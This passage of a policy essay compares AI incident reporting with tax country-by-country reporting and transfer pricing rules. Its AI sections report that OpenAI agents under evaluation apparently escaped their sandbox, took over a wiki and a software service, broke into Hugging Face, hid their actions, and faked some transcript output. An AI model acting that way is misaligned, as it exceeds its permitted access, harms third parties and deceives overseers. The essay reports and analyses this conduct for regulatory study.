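- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

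The public therefore first learned of the hack from the victim and got the explanation from OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But SB 53 had not required a report. According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

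SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes these as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Nobody died or was injured, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. A developer shouldn't have to file a report every time its model misbehaves in a test of whether it will, but this justifies the exception only while the misbehaviour stays inside the test.

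A shorter deadline would not have helped, because a duty to report incidents does little about an incident the developer hasn't recognised. OpenAI went public within about a day of working out what had happened, sooner than even New York's 72-hour deadline requires. The delay came earlier, when the company had evidence in its own systems but did not understand it. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July.

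A duty to report near misses might help more. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover it discovered on 5 July, a capable regulator would have had two days before the tests resumed to ask what else the agents had been doing.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The proposal would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, but the takeover of the German wiki probably doesn't, because the agents stole nothing.

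### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

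The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own staff from accessing it too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in that report, while the private version had more than a hundred.

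Within these limits the review looks careful. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, and the researchers began with about 285 transcripts of agents at work. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether this was enough, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. METR also writes that its report notes any other redactions important to its conclusions. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

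The researchers needed that access because they could not read everything themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and METR found AI agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. About 7% of the transcripts also contained output that the agents had faked. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes, but they can't rule out having missed better ones.

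The biggest gap is that nobody outside OpenAI examined the company's conduct. A regulator would surely want to know whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June, but only OpenAI has so far given an account of that decision. The account is not especially flattering to the company, which makes it more credible. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records with little success.

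METR also writes that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because access would not depend on the developer's invitation.

### Self-declaration and the reasons for secrecy

The open letter in Uuk's newsletter objects that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its supporters, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since Article 92 gives the AI Office a way to check. But checking requires staff, and the Office's AI safety team had 38 people in July, according to Soares.

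The complaint applies better to the state laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Developers have real reasons to hold information back. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access to a model can help an outsider work out how it is built, extract its training data or copy its abilities. A complete account of how the agents broke into Hugging Face would also help future attackers.

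California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report with other parts of government (California Legislature). Legislators may see a version that omits whatever the company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report.

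In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI and other technology companies had argued that it would chill the AI economy. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener then left the audits out of SB 53. He now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. Kwon and Casper want more oversight of internal models but accept that badly written rules could burden legitimate research.

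Trade secrets and security are good reasons to keep a report from competitors and the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from the regulator. Multinationals have trade secrets too, and a transfer pricing auditor can still demand the contracts and e-mails behind a royalty. Sharing the data carries some risk, since a government office can leak or be hacked. The better argument for summaries is that officials may be unable to use anything longer. A disaster agency that received 1,300 transcripts like the ones from OpenAI would struggle to read them, as METR's researchers did.

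## Country-by-country reporting

Tax authorities have also had to choose between summaries too thin to be useful and files too long to read. Their main compromise is the country-by-country report, a yearly table in which a large multinational lists its revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets for each country. De Simone and Olbert explain in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (2021) that before 2016, tax authorities could see a multinational's local returns but had only a limited view of what the group did abroad.

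The rules come from the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015), usually called the Action 13 report because it was the thirteenth part of a project against profit shifting. The main purpose of the country-by-country table is to help tax authorities decide which corporate groups to audit.

### How the report works

A multinational group has to file a country-by-country report if its worldwide revenue in the previous year was at least €750 million. The OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85% to 90% of multinational groups while covering those that control about 90% of corporate revenue. The report must list every country where the group has a company resident for tax purposes, however small its business there.

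For each country, the group reports ten figures: revenue from outsiders, revenue from affiliates, total revenue, profit before tax, tax paid, tax owed for the year, stated capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets. It also lists its companies in each country and ticks boxes to show what each one does, such as manufacturing or holding patents, or that it is dormant. The form ends with a space for comments.

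*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) describes the filing process. The parent company collects the data from its subsidiaries and adds them up by country. It sends the report to its own country's tax authority, which passes it on to the other countries where the group operates. Officials there use it to judge how risky the group is. The parent must file within a year of its accounts closing. Governments exchanged the first reports in June 2018, 18 months after the end of the first year covered.

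The OECD kept the country-by-country report cheap to prepare. A company may take its figures from published accounts, local accounts or internal management accounts, provided it uses the same source every year, and it need not reconcile them with its consolidated accounts. This makes tables from different corporate groups harder to compare. The OECD also advises governments not to require an outside auditor's certificate. Tax administrations have found enough mistakes that the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes* refers companies to a list of the most common ones.

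### What a mismatch looks like

In the earlier royalty example, a company in country A earns 100 and pays 80 of it to an affiliate in country B that owns a patent. If the figures are in millions of euros, the main columns of the group's report might look like this:

| Country | Revenue from outsiders | Revenue from affiliates | Profit | Tax paid | Employees | Tangible assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
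| A | 900 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 300 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The affiliate in B has five of the group's 2,005 employees and 80% of its profit, or €16 million per employee compared with €10,000 in A. All of the affiliate's revenue comes from the rest of the group, and it pays tax at 5%. An auditor in A would want to know why so much of the group's profit is in B.

However, a fair royalty would be flagged in the same way. If the affiliate charged 30, the arm's-length figure in the example, it would still earn €6 million per employee, compared with €35,000 in A, because owning a patent takes few people. The table has no column for intangible assets, and it doesn't show that the 80 is a royalty or which country it came from. Some countries, mainly Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, wanted groups to report royalties, interest and service fees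 between affiliates as well. Others preferred the shorter table, and the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) still has the original columns.

Because the table proves so little, governments may only make "appropriate use" of it. The OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017) defines this as assessing transfer pricing risk and other profit-shifting risks, and compiling economic statistics. Officials may open an audit or ask questions based on the table, but they may not calculate a tax bill from it.

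Suppose country A ignored this rule and allocated the group's €100 million profit by number of employees. It would claim €99.75 million of the profit and collect €24.9 million in tax, when the right amount is €17.5 million. Once the two governments discussed the case, A would have to give up the claim promptly, and other countries could stop sending it reports. To find the right amount, A's auditors would need the group's detailed transfer pricing files.

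### Countries that do not receive the reports

Before a government can get a report on every large multinational in its territory, it needs its own reporting law, an exchange agreement, legal protection for confidential data, and safeguards against inappropriate use. Under the main multilateral agreement, the two governments exchanging reports must also have named each other as partners.

*OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (Dancau, 2025) summarises an OECD review of 142 jurisdictions. More than 120 had laws requiring country-by-country reporting, 101 had agreements to exchange the reports, and 107 had undergone a data protection review that required no improvement plan. Only 89 had adequate safeguards on how the reports are used, so at most 89 met all four conditions.

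Poorer countries are the most likely to lack access to the confidential reports. Fair Tax Mark's *Public Country-by-Country Reporting (pCbCR)* (2026) reports that most low-income and lower-middle-income countries have none. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Tapping into the potential of public country-by-country reporting for African countries* explains the problem in Africa, where few large multinationals have their parent company. African tax authorities therefore depend on reports from abroad, but only a handful of African countries seem to have met the OECD's confidentiality standards. The FACT Coalition's *PCbCR and the Global South* (2024), which draws on interviews with tax officials, also concludes that the system excludes many poorer countries. All three organisations campaign for public reports, but the OECD's own conditions make their account plausible.

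A government that doesn't meet the OECD's conditions for receiving country-by-country reports can't ask the local subsidiary for them instead. The OECD allows local filing only as a backup, and only for governments that meet the same conditions. Companies are right to worry about leaks, but safeguards take staff and money to build, so the tax authorities that know least about multinationals are often the last to get the reports.

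### How companies responded

The €750 million revenue threshold has been useful to researchers because companies just above it have to file and similar companies just below it don't. Some studies compare these two groups directly, a method called regression discontinuity. Others use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the rule took effect.

In *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Joshi (2020) used both methods to study the rule's introduction in the European Union. Affected firms' effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. Joshi also found signs that firms were shifting less profit, but only from 2018, and judged that the rule's effect on shifting had so far been limited.

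Hugger applied difference-in-differences to more than 11,000 companies from almost 100 countries and found that effective tax rates rose by about one percentage point after country-by-country reporting began, though the companies' total tax payments did not rise. Effective tax rates rose more among companies whose risk of detection had increased more, as the standard model of deterrence predicts.

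A group's effective tax rate can rise without any government collecting more tax, because the rate is tax divided by profit. A group that pays 20 on a profit of 100 has a rate of 20%. If its profit falls to 95 and it still pays 20, its rate rises to about 21%. Hugger suggests that companies covered by the rule may have reduced their economic activity or used past losses to lower their tax bills, but does not consider the evidence conclusive.

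De Simone and Olbert found that filing groups also responded by building up operations in countries with preferential tax regimes, which the OECD presumably did not want. They studied multinationals' European subsidiaries from 2012 to 2018, and looked separately at six such countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Switzerland. After the rule took effect, tangible assets as a share of total assets rose by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points more at filing groups' subsidiaries in these countries than at subsidiaries of groups below the threshold. Labour expense rose by 5.2 points more. These differences amount to roughly €14 million to €16 million of extra equipment and buildings per subsidiary, and €4.6 million of extra labour expense.

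The increases in other European countries were smaller, and De Simone and Olbert detected no change in the groups' total investment. The groups therefore seem to have moved investment to places where they already booked profits. They also closed tax haven subsidiaries, whose presence in the new list of companies would have looked bad. Their capital spending became less responsive to business opportunities, so some of the moves may have been wasteful.

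In the example, the group could move 200 employees from A to B and leave the royalty at 80. Ignoring the cost of the move, profit per employee in B would drop from €16 million to about €390,000. The table would look much less suspicious, the group would pay the same tax, and country A would have lost 200 jobs as well as the tax revenue.

These findings are compatible if companies responded in different ways. Some probably gave up their riskiest arrangements, which would explain the higher effective tax rates. Others made their existing arrangements easier to defend by adding staff and equipment, which brings high-tax countries no revenue. The report seems to have deterred some avoidance, but a rise of one or two points in effective tax rates overstates the benefit to governments.

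Some companies also avoided the report by staying below the threshold. Hugger found that by 2018 the concentration of companies just below it was more than 20% higher than before the rule. Hugger's later article, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, finds that private companies and more tax-aggressive companies were especially likely to stay below the threshold. Not every case is deliberate. The electronics company HTC fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after selling much of its business to Google, possibly without considering the reporting rules.

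This avoidance makes the research less certain, because comparing companies around the threshold is less reliable if some of them chose their side. The results may also not apply to all companies. Hugger's later article says that EU companies largely drive its estimates, and cites a study by Nessa and colleagues that found no effect on profit shifting by American groups. A company with revenue of €760 million may also behave differently from one with a hundred times as much.

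### What publishing the reports adds

The reports in these studies were confidential, so only tax authorities could scrutinize them. Publishing reports also opens them to customers, journalists and campaigners, and to governments that can't get the confidential version.

The EU first tried this with banks, which have had to publish a simpler table since 2014. Hugger summarises two early studies. Overesch and Wolff found that the affected banks' effective tax rates rose by 2.5 percentage points, mainly among banks with affiliates in tax havens. Joshi, Outslay and Persson found that banks shifted less profit through their financial affiliates, which the rule covered, and more through their non-financial affiliates, which it didn't.

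A newer EU directive extends publication to other industries, with the same €750 million threshold. About 6,000 multinationals are due to publish by the end of 2026. They must give separate figures for each EU country and for the tax havens on the EU's lists.

Australia published its first 382 reports on 12 November 2026. The reports cover groups with global income of at least $1 billion and give separate figures for Australia and 40 other jurisdictions (Leigh and Mulino 2026, *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight*). The draft Australian rules required companies to take the figures from audited consolidated accounts, so that readers could check them. Shroff (2024), writing for the bank Nomura in *Representation for Australia Public CbCR*, objected that many groups prepare their confidential reports from local accounts and would have to do the work twice.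 The duplication is a real burden, but using audited accounts would make the public reports easier to verify than the confidential ones.

The Australian reports have already raised a flag like the one in the example. Apple reported nearly $37 billion of income in Singapore and paid 9.4% tax on it, according to the FACT Coalition's *Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026). Almost 90% of its revenue there came from other Apple companies. As with country B, these figures alone can't show whether Apple's internal prices were wrong. Leigh and Mulino, the Australian ministers responsible, say the same about mismatches in general. The FACT Coalition, however, takes the Apple figures as proof that transfer pricing rules are broken.

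Public reports are useful only if companies complete them. By the end of September 2026, Fair Tax Mark had rated the EU reports of 650 groups and judged 54% to be good or better. Another 39% gave figures only for the country where they filed. In the example, a company doing this would publish the row for A and omit the row for B, so readers would see modest profits and have no reason to look for the rest. Only 37% of American groups earned a good rating. Fair Tax Mark certifies companies for good tax conduct and sets a high bar, but it is easy to check how many countries a report covers.

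*Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) tested whether companies changed their behaviour before they had to publish anything. It compared listed European companies above and below the threshold from 2019 to 2023, before and after the EU agreed on the directive in 2021. Tax authorities already had the confidential reports, so the directive's new threat was public disclosure.

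Soffe and Incerti found no effect across all industries combined. But effective tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy and utilities and in real estate, two industries that had been getting a lot of bad press. The increase was concentrated among companies with an ESG score (a rating of environmental, social and governance performance), which they treat as a sign that a company has a reputation to protect. The directive exempts banks, and large banks' rates fell by more than 7 points. Soffe and Incerti suggest that campaigners had turned their attention to other industries and that banks took advantage.

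The result for energy and real estate is less solid than the size of the effect suggests. It comes from two industries within a sample that showed no overall effect. The global minimum tax that governments agreed on in 2021, which has the same €750 million threshold, could also explain it. Soffe and Incerti reply that a minimum tax should not affect companies with reputations to protect any more than it affects other companies, and that it applies to banks too. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address the windfall taxes that several European governments put on energy companies in 2022 and 2023. The study also excludes technology companies, because of changes in digital services taxes, so it has no direct evidence on the industry closest to AI.

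Still, publicity plausibly works only where somebody is paying attention. Newspapers have begun to use the new EU figures. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax disclosures reveal gulf* (2026), for example, compares technology giants with other multinationals. A medium-sized packaging company probably has less to fear from such coverage than Apple does.

### A standard table for AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of the country-by-country report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what information developers should disclose about the models they use internally. The paper proposes 15 example questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

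A regulator could turn some of these questions into a yearly table with a row for each model instead of each country. For an invented developer, it might look like this:

| Model | Training operations | Share of internal AI use | Usually runs without human steering for | Safety staff assigned | Days of outside testing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 15% | Minutes | 40 | 60 | 12 |
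| Internal model | 6 × 10²⁶ | 80% | Days | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Older model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5% | Minutes | 4 | 20 | 3 |

The company uses the internal model for most of its work and runs it for days at a time, but only six safety staff monitor it and no outsider has tested it. Its usage per safety employee is about 36 times that of the released model. An inspector with time to examine only one model should choose this one. There may be an innocent explanation, as there was for country B. For instance, the company may rely on automatic monitors that need few people.

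About 7,000 multinational groups submitted country-by-country reports in 2018, so tax authorities need these reports to choose which groups to audit. An AI regulator has only a handful of developers to examine, so it needs less help choosing among them than deciding which models and uses to examine at each one.

### Can developers count these things?

The tax report requires figures that companies mostly have already. Profit, revenue and tax come from accounts, and accountants have spent a long time agreeing on their definitions. By a rough count, only six of the 15 questions from Charnock and colleagues call for a number or something close to one. These include the share of internal computing that goes to internal models, the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and the number of employees with access. Most of the others call for descriptions, such as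 which uses the company prohibits. The descriptions could be valuable, but a regulator would struggle to compare them across companies.

Even numerical disclosures need definitions. A developer with 30 full-time safety researchers and 100 engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety could report 30, 50 or 130 safety staff without lying. The OECD addressed a similar problem by asking for full-time equivalents, which would give 50 here, but the rules would still have to define safety work. Training computation is easier to define, though the rules would have to specify whether it includes later rounds of training and the computing power used to generate training data.

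Incidents are the hardest to count. One developer might report an attack like the one on Hugging Face as a single incident, while another might count the agents' earlier takeover of a software service separately. A regulator could make a rule for this case, but new kinds of incident will keep appearing.

An AI developer's numbers are also harder to check. The tax authority in A can compare the row for A with the local company's tax return. An AI regulator usually has no second record of what a developer does internally, although cloud providers' data might help it check the column on computing power.

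### Do the numbers track risk?

The tax table has a column for profit, which is what companies shift, but no column in the AI table measures danger directly. Training computation is only a rough guide to it, and Charnock and colleagues note that giving a model more computing power while it runs can raise its abilities far beyond what its training would suggest. They also recommend reporting scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, but concede that the best models may be close to the top of the scale, where scores provide little information.

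A developer that reports fewer incidents may just be worse at noticing them. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in a year. One notices 40% of them and reports 20, while the other notices 10% and reports 5. The second looks four times as safe, even though both had the same number of incidents. The question Charnock and colleagues ask about testing safeguards could help correct for this. If each company planted fake incidents and reported the share its monitors caught, a regulator could divide 20 by 0.4 and 5 by 0.1, and get 50 both times. Real incidents may be harder to catch than planted ones, so this would probably underestimate the total, but it would be much better than comparing the raw counts.

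A yearly table would also be slow. On the tax timetable, a report on 2026 could arrive as late as December 2027, about 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face. A tax authority can wait that long, but an AI company may train a model, use it heavily and replace it in less time. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The rest of the table could follow the same schedule, since most of it would change little from one quarter to the next.

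### Could developers game the table?

Companies clustered just below the €750 million revenue threshold, which suggests that some AI developers would also try to stay below a threshold. The largest developers could not realistically avoid a revenue threshold this way, because they are too far above it. A threshold based on the computation used to train each model would be easier to avoid. A developer could stop training just short of it, or split the training into two runs if the rules did not add them together.

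The OECD requires a group above the revenue threshold to list every country, including those where it does almost no business. A large AI developer could likewise have to list every model that does important internal work, whatever the model's size. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as writing research code, generating training data or maintaining core systems, so a model still counts after its public release. A definition limited to unreleased models would remove a model from the table on the day of its release, even if it was still helping to train its successor.

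Developers could also make changes just to improve the figures they report. Multinationals had to spend money to make their low-tax subsidiaries look busier, but an AI developer could raise its number of safety staff at almost no cost by changing job titles. It could also have a human expert approve every change to the training process, but give that expert 500 changes a day, too many to review carefully.

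However, the regulator would welcome some responses to the table. Moving 200 employees to country B does nothing for country A, but hiring 200 competent safety researchers might make a model safer. The regulator should therefore choose columns that it wants companies to improve and that are hard to fake. Days of testing by an outside organisation would be a good choice, since the organisation could confirm the figure. The number of safety staff would be a poor choice unless inspectors could check what work those staff did.

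### Who should see the table?

Charnock and colleagues want to give the public summaries and reserve the sensitive details for regulators and trusted outside organisations. They worry that a full account of how a developer divides its computing power would reveal its research strategy and push competitors to speed up their own internal work. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. Some facts could be made public after a delay, such as which public model an internal one is based on.

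In the invented table, the number of outside testing days and the broad category of unsupervised running time could probably be public without much harm. The exact share of internal use is more sensitive. A developer might accept publishing a range, such as "more than half", which would be enough to show outsiders that an untested model accounted for most internal use.

The tax evidence gives two reasons to publish at least part of the table. Soffe and Incerti's results have weaknesses, but they suggest that companies under scrutiny respond to the prospect of publicity, and the big AI developers are under plenty of scrutiny. The results also suggest that exempt companies may behave worse while attention is on the companies that must report, so a regulator should be wary of exempting groups such as developers that sell only to other businesses.

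The second reason is that most governments will never regulate a frontier developer directly. A country that uses AI heavily but has no developers of its own would depend on reports from the United States, the EU or China, much as African tax authorities depend on reports from the countries where parent companies are based. If governments shared the full table only with partners that had passed a security review, many of the same countries would probably fail it. The security concern is stronger for AI than for tax, because a leak might help somebody steal a model or get past its safeguards. A public summary would at least give the excluded governments something to ask about.

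Regulators would also need a rule on appropriate use of the table. The OECD forbids governments to calculate tax from its table partly because two countries could end up taxing the same profit. AI has no exact equivalent of this double taxation, but the invented developer's table is no better as proof than the one for countries A and B. If the table shows an untested internal model that runs for days, a regulator should be able to request documents or order a test, but not impose a fine on that evidence alone. A developer that knew this would have less reason to make its numbers look reassuring.

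## Documentation duties and the growth of tax advice

When a country-by-country report raises a suspicion, auditors turn to the company's own written justification of its prices. The OECD's Action 13 report sets out two standard documents for this. The master file describes the whole group, including its structure, main businesses, patents and other intangibles, and financing. The local file covers the group's company in one country, listing its important dealings with affiliates and explaining why unrelated companies would have agreed to the same prices.

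In the royalty example, country A's auditors would learn from the master file that the affiliate in country B owns the patent. The local file would list the royalty of 80, the method used to set it, and the licences between unrelated companies that the group considers similar. The auditors could then dispute whether those licences are similar, instead of having to build their own analysis from the beginning.

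### How penalty protection works

The United States uses penalties to get companies to write such files. The IRS's *Effectiveness of Internal Revenue Code Section 6662(e)* (2001), a report to the Senate, explains the main rule. If the IRS corrects a company's transfer prices by more than $5 million or 10% of its gross receipts, whichever is lower, the company owes the missing tax plus a penalty of 20% of it. The penalty rises to 40% if the correction exceeds $20 million or 20% of receipts, again whichever is lower. The company avoids the penalty if it reasonably tried to find the arm's-length price, wrote down its reasoning in time, and hands over the file within 30 days of a request. The file has to explain why the company chose its pricing method and why it rejected the alternatives.

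Documentation generally counts as on time if it is ready by the day the company files its tax return. A company therefore can't wait until an auditor arrives to justify a price, but it can set the price in January and look for reasons more than a year later.

Suppose country A applied these rules to the royalty example, and the company charged $80 million instead of $30 million. The correction is $50 million and the missing tax is $12.5 million. The penalty is 40% of the missing tax, or $5 million, unless the company has an adequate file.

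This gives companies a good reason to write the file, but it also weakens deterrence. Overcharging gains the group 10 if nobody notices. If the auditors notice, and country B refunds its share of the tax, the group loses the 10 and pays the penalty of 5. By the earlier formula, overcharging is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10/15, or about 67%. Without the penalty, it is worthwhile unless discovery is certain. The IRS limits the problem by protecting companies only if their files are adequate and reasonable, so deterrence depends heavily on whether its examiners can recognise a bad file.

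Some countries also put the burden of proof on the company. Suppose the available licences are too different from the group's own to show whether 80 is too high. The company keeps its price if the tax authority has the burden of proof, but loses if the burden is its own. The burden matters most when nobody knows the right answer, or when the company never made the forecast that would have helped to find it. According to Lohse and Riedel (2013), in *Do Transfer Pricing Laws Limit International Income Shifting?*, European countries mostly shift the burden to the company if its file is missing or inadequate.

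### What examiners find in the files

For its 2001 report, the IRS surveyed 696 companies anonymously and sent teams to review the files of 25 multinationals. Most companies had made a real effort with their documentation, especially for the transactions most likely to attract an audit. The quality of the files varied widely, but examiners found them very useful for identifying issues early. The IRS also found some evidence that writing a file made companies analyse their prices more carefully beforehand. But the IRS was judging its own rules, and a file that saves an examiner time does not necessarily bring in more tax.

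By 2018 some people in the field thought that the quality of documentation had declined, according to an advisory council. The IRS's *Transfer pricing documentation best practices frequently asked questions (FAQs)* lists common faults in response. In one example, a company searches a commercial database for comparable licences, finds none, and switches to another pricing method. Its legal department has a list of hundreds of licences with outsiders, but the tax department never asked for it. An examiner who reads only the documentation would not learn that the list exists.

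In another example, an American distributor of heavy machinery loses money because demand falls unexpectedly. A good file would explain the fall in demand, while a bad one would rely on comparison companies chosen to make the loss look normal. The examiner might need several rounds of questions to work out what is wrong with them.

A small change in the comparison group can determine whether a company passes. Suppose a distributor has a profit margin of 2%, and seven supposedly similar companies have margins of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9%. Examiners often use the middle half of the results as the acceptable range, which here runs from 2% to 7%, so the distributor just passes. Without the company at 1%, the range starts at 4% and the distributor fails. The IRS advises companies to check whether their result depends on a single comparison. An examiner can run the same check, but needs to know the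 industry to judge whether the company at 1% belongs in the group.

### Chile's 2011 reform

Chile adopted the OECD's approach almost all at once. From the 2012 tax year, multinationals had to report every transaction with foreign affiliates and the method used to price it. The law moved the burden of proof to companies, and the tax authority hired specialised auditors and set up a transfer pricing unit. Bustos and colleagues cite ratings of 32 countries by experts at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). In these ratings, Chile's transfer pricing risk for companies rose from the second-lowest in 2010 to the fourth-highest in 2012.

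The researchers had tax and customs records from 2007 to 2015 for all but the smallest internationally active firms, including 2,755 multinationals. They used an event study, which estimates an effect separately for each year before and after a change. For royalties, interest and services, they compared what each firm paid its affiliates with what it paid unrelated companies. The two kinds of payment had followed parallel trends before the reform, so the reform probably caused any divergence afterwards.

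There was no such break. If the reform had worked, the extra 4.9% or so that firms paid affiliates for each percentage point of lower tax should have shrunk. It rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. In the estimate that runs to 2013, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall to 4.2% but no lower. The interval for the estimate that runs to 2014 includes a larger fall, from 4.7% to 3.3%. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large reduction than against a modest one.

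Goods were harder to study because customs records don't show whether the buyer and seller are related. The researchers selected firms whose reported trade with affiliates in a country roughly equalled all their trade with that country. They compared these firms' prices with what domestic firms paid or charged for the same products. Neither import nor export prices changed, though the export estimates are less precise.

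Multinationals also did not pay significantly more tax than other internationally active firms. The estimated change ranges from −0.18% to +0.58%, depending on which years are included. The study cites a separate estimate that profit shifting was costing Chile the equivalent of 20% of the corporate tax that multinationals paid. The researchers also looked separately at several subgroups, including multinationals with affiliates in tax havens and Chilean-owned groups, and found no significant increase in any of them. Bustos and colleagues report the same results in the 2026 version of the study.

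The tax authority audited 211 of the multinationals, about 8% of the sample, and only 33 of them paid more tax as a result. From 2011 to 2015 these audits brought in $68.1 million. Enforcement seems to have improved a lot since then. KPMG's *Chile* (2026) reports that 125 audits completed in 2025 brought in nearly $103 million, and the tax authority says it now uses data analysis to choose whom to audit. Larger collections don't prove that companies shift less profit, but they suggest that results from the reform's early years may understate what its legal powers can achieve when they are used more effectively.

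### How advisers turned compliance into tax planning

The reform had a large effect on accounting firms. Between 2010 and 2014, the number of transfer pricing experts at the Big Four in Chile rose from 8 to 95. The researchers got these numbers by asking senior consultants, and the 2026 version of their paper adds employment records that also show a steep rise.

Interviews with consultants and companies' tax staff suggest that most companies first hired advisers because they couldn't complete the new forms properly on their own. One former consultant, who had moved to Chile after the reform, said, "In 2012, I came as an evangelizer, knocking on doors." To complete the forms, advisers had to put a company's internal transactions in order, which showed them where it could save tax. Another former consultant recalled telling clients every year that they were losing money on particular transactions,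 until they eventually changed their prices.

Bustos and colleagues set out the logic in a model, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose an adviser would cost a company 8 in fees and disruption but save it only 5 through tax planning, so the company doesn't hire one. Then a reform adds paperwork that costs 10 to do in-house but only 4 with an adviser. Tougher enforcement also cuts the gain from tax planning from 5 to 3. An adviser would now save the company 6 on paperwork and 3 on tax, or 9 in total, so the company hires one and starts shifting profit, which it hadn't done before. If the reform had only toughened enforcement, an adviser would have saved the company just 3, and it would not have hired one.

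Companies that already had advisers would shift less after this reform, because their gain also falls from 5 to 3. The two effects could cancel out, which would fit the Chilean results. According to the model, a reform is more likely to work if it adds a lot of enforcement for each new form it requires.

Accounting firms could expand quickly because the rules were international. They brought in experts from countries such as Argentina, Colombia and Venezuela, who already knew similar rules and then trained Chilean staff. The tax authority could not easily keep up. Consultants said that it had fewer people than the firms and paid them much less, and that the official who wrote Chile's regulation later joined a Big Four firm at a very high salary.

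The researchers tested one of the strategies that consultants described, which was to concentrate services such as marketing and personnel in fewer, carefully chosen countries. After the reform, multinationals paid affiliates in fewer countries. The drop in the number of countries was largest for services and did not extend to tax havens.

However, the link between advisers and profit shifting is less certain than the null results. Concentrating services can also save money for reasons other than tax, as the interviewees said. Chilean tax filings don't show whether an outside adviser helped prepare them, so the study could not compare companies with and without advisers.

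### Why other studies find that documentation works

Lohse and Riedel reached a much more favourable conclusion. They followed 32,508 affiliates of multinationals in 26 European countries from 1999 to 2009, while many of these countries introduced or tightened documentation rules. When the tax rate was 10 percentage points higher, affiliates reported profits about 3.9% lower on average, which suggests that groups were moving profit elsewhere. Documentation rules reduced this response by about half, and special transfer pricing penalties reduced it further. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Gauß, Kortenhaus and colleagues, 2022), a later European study, also treats tighter transfer pricing rules as a real constraint on profit shifting.

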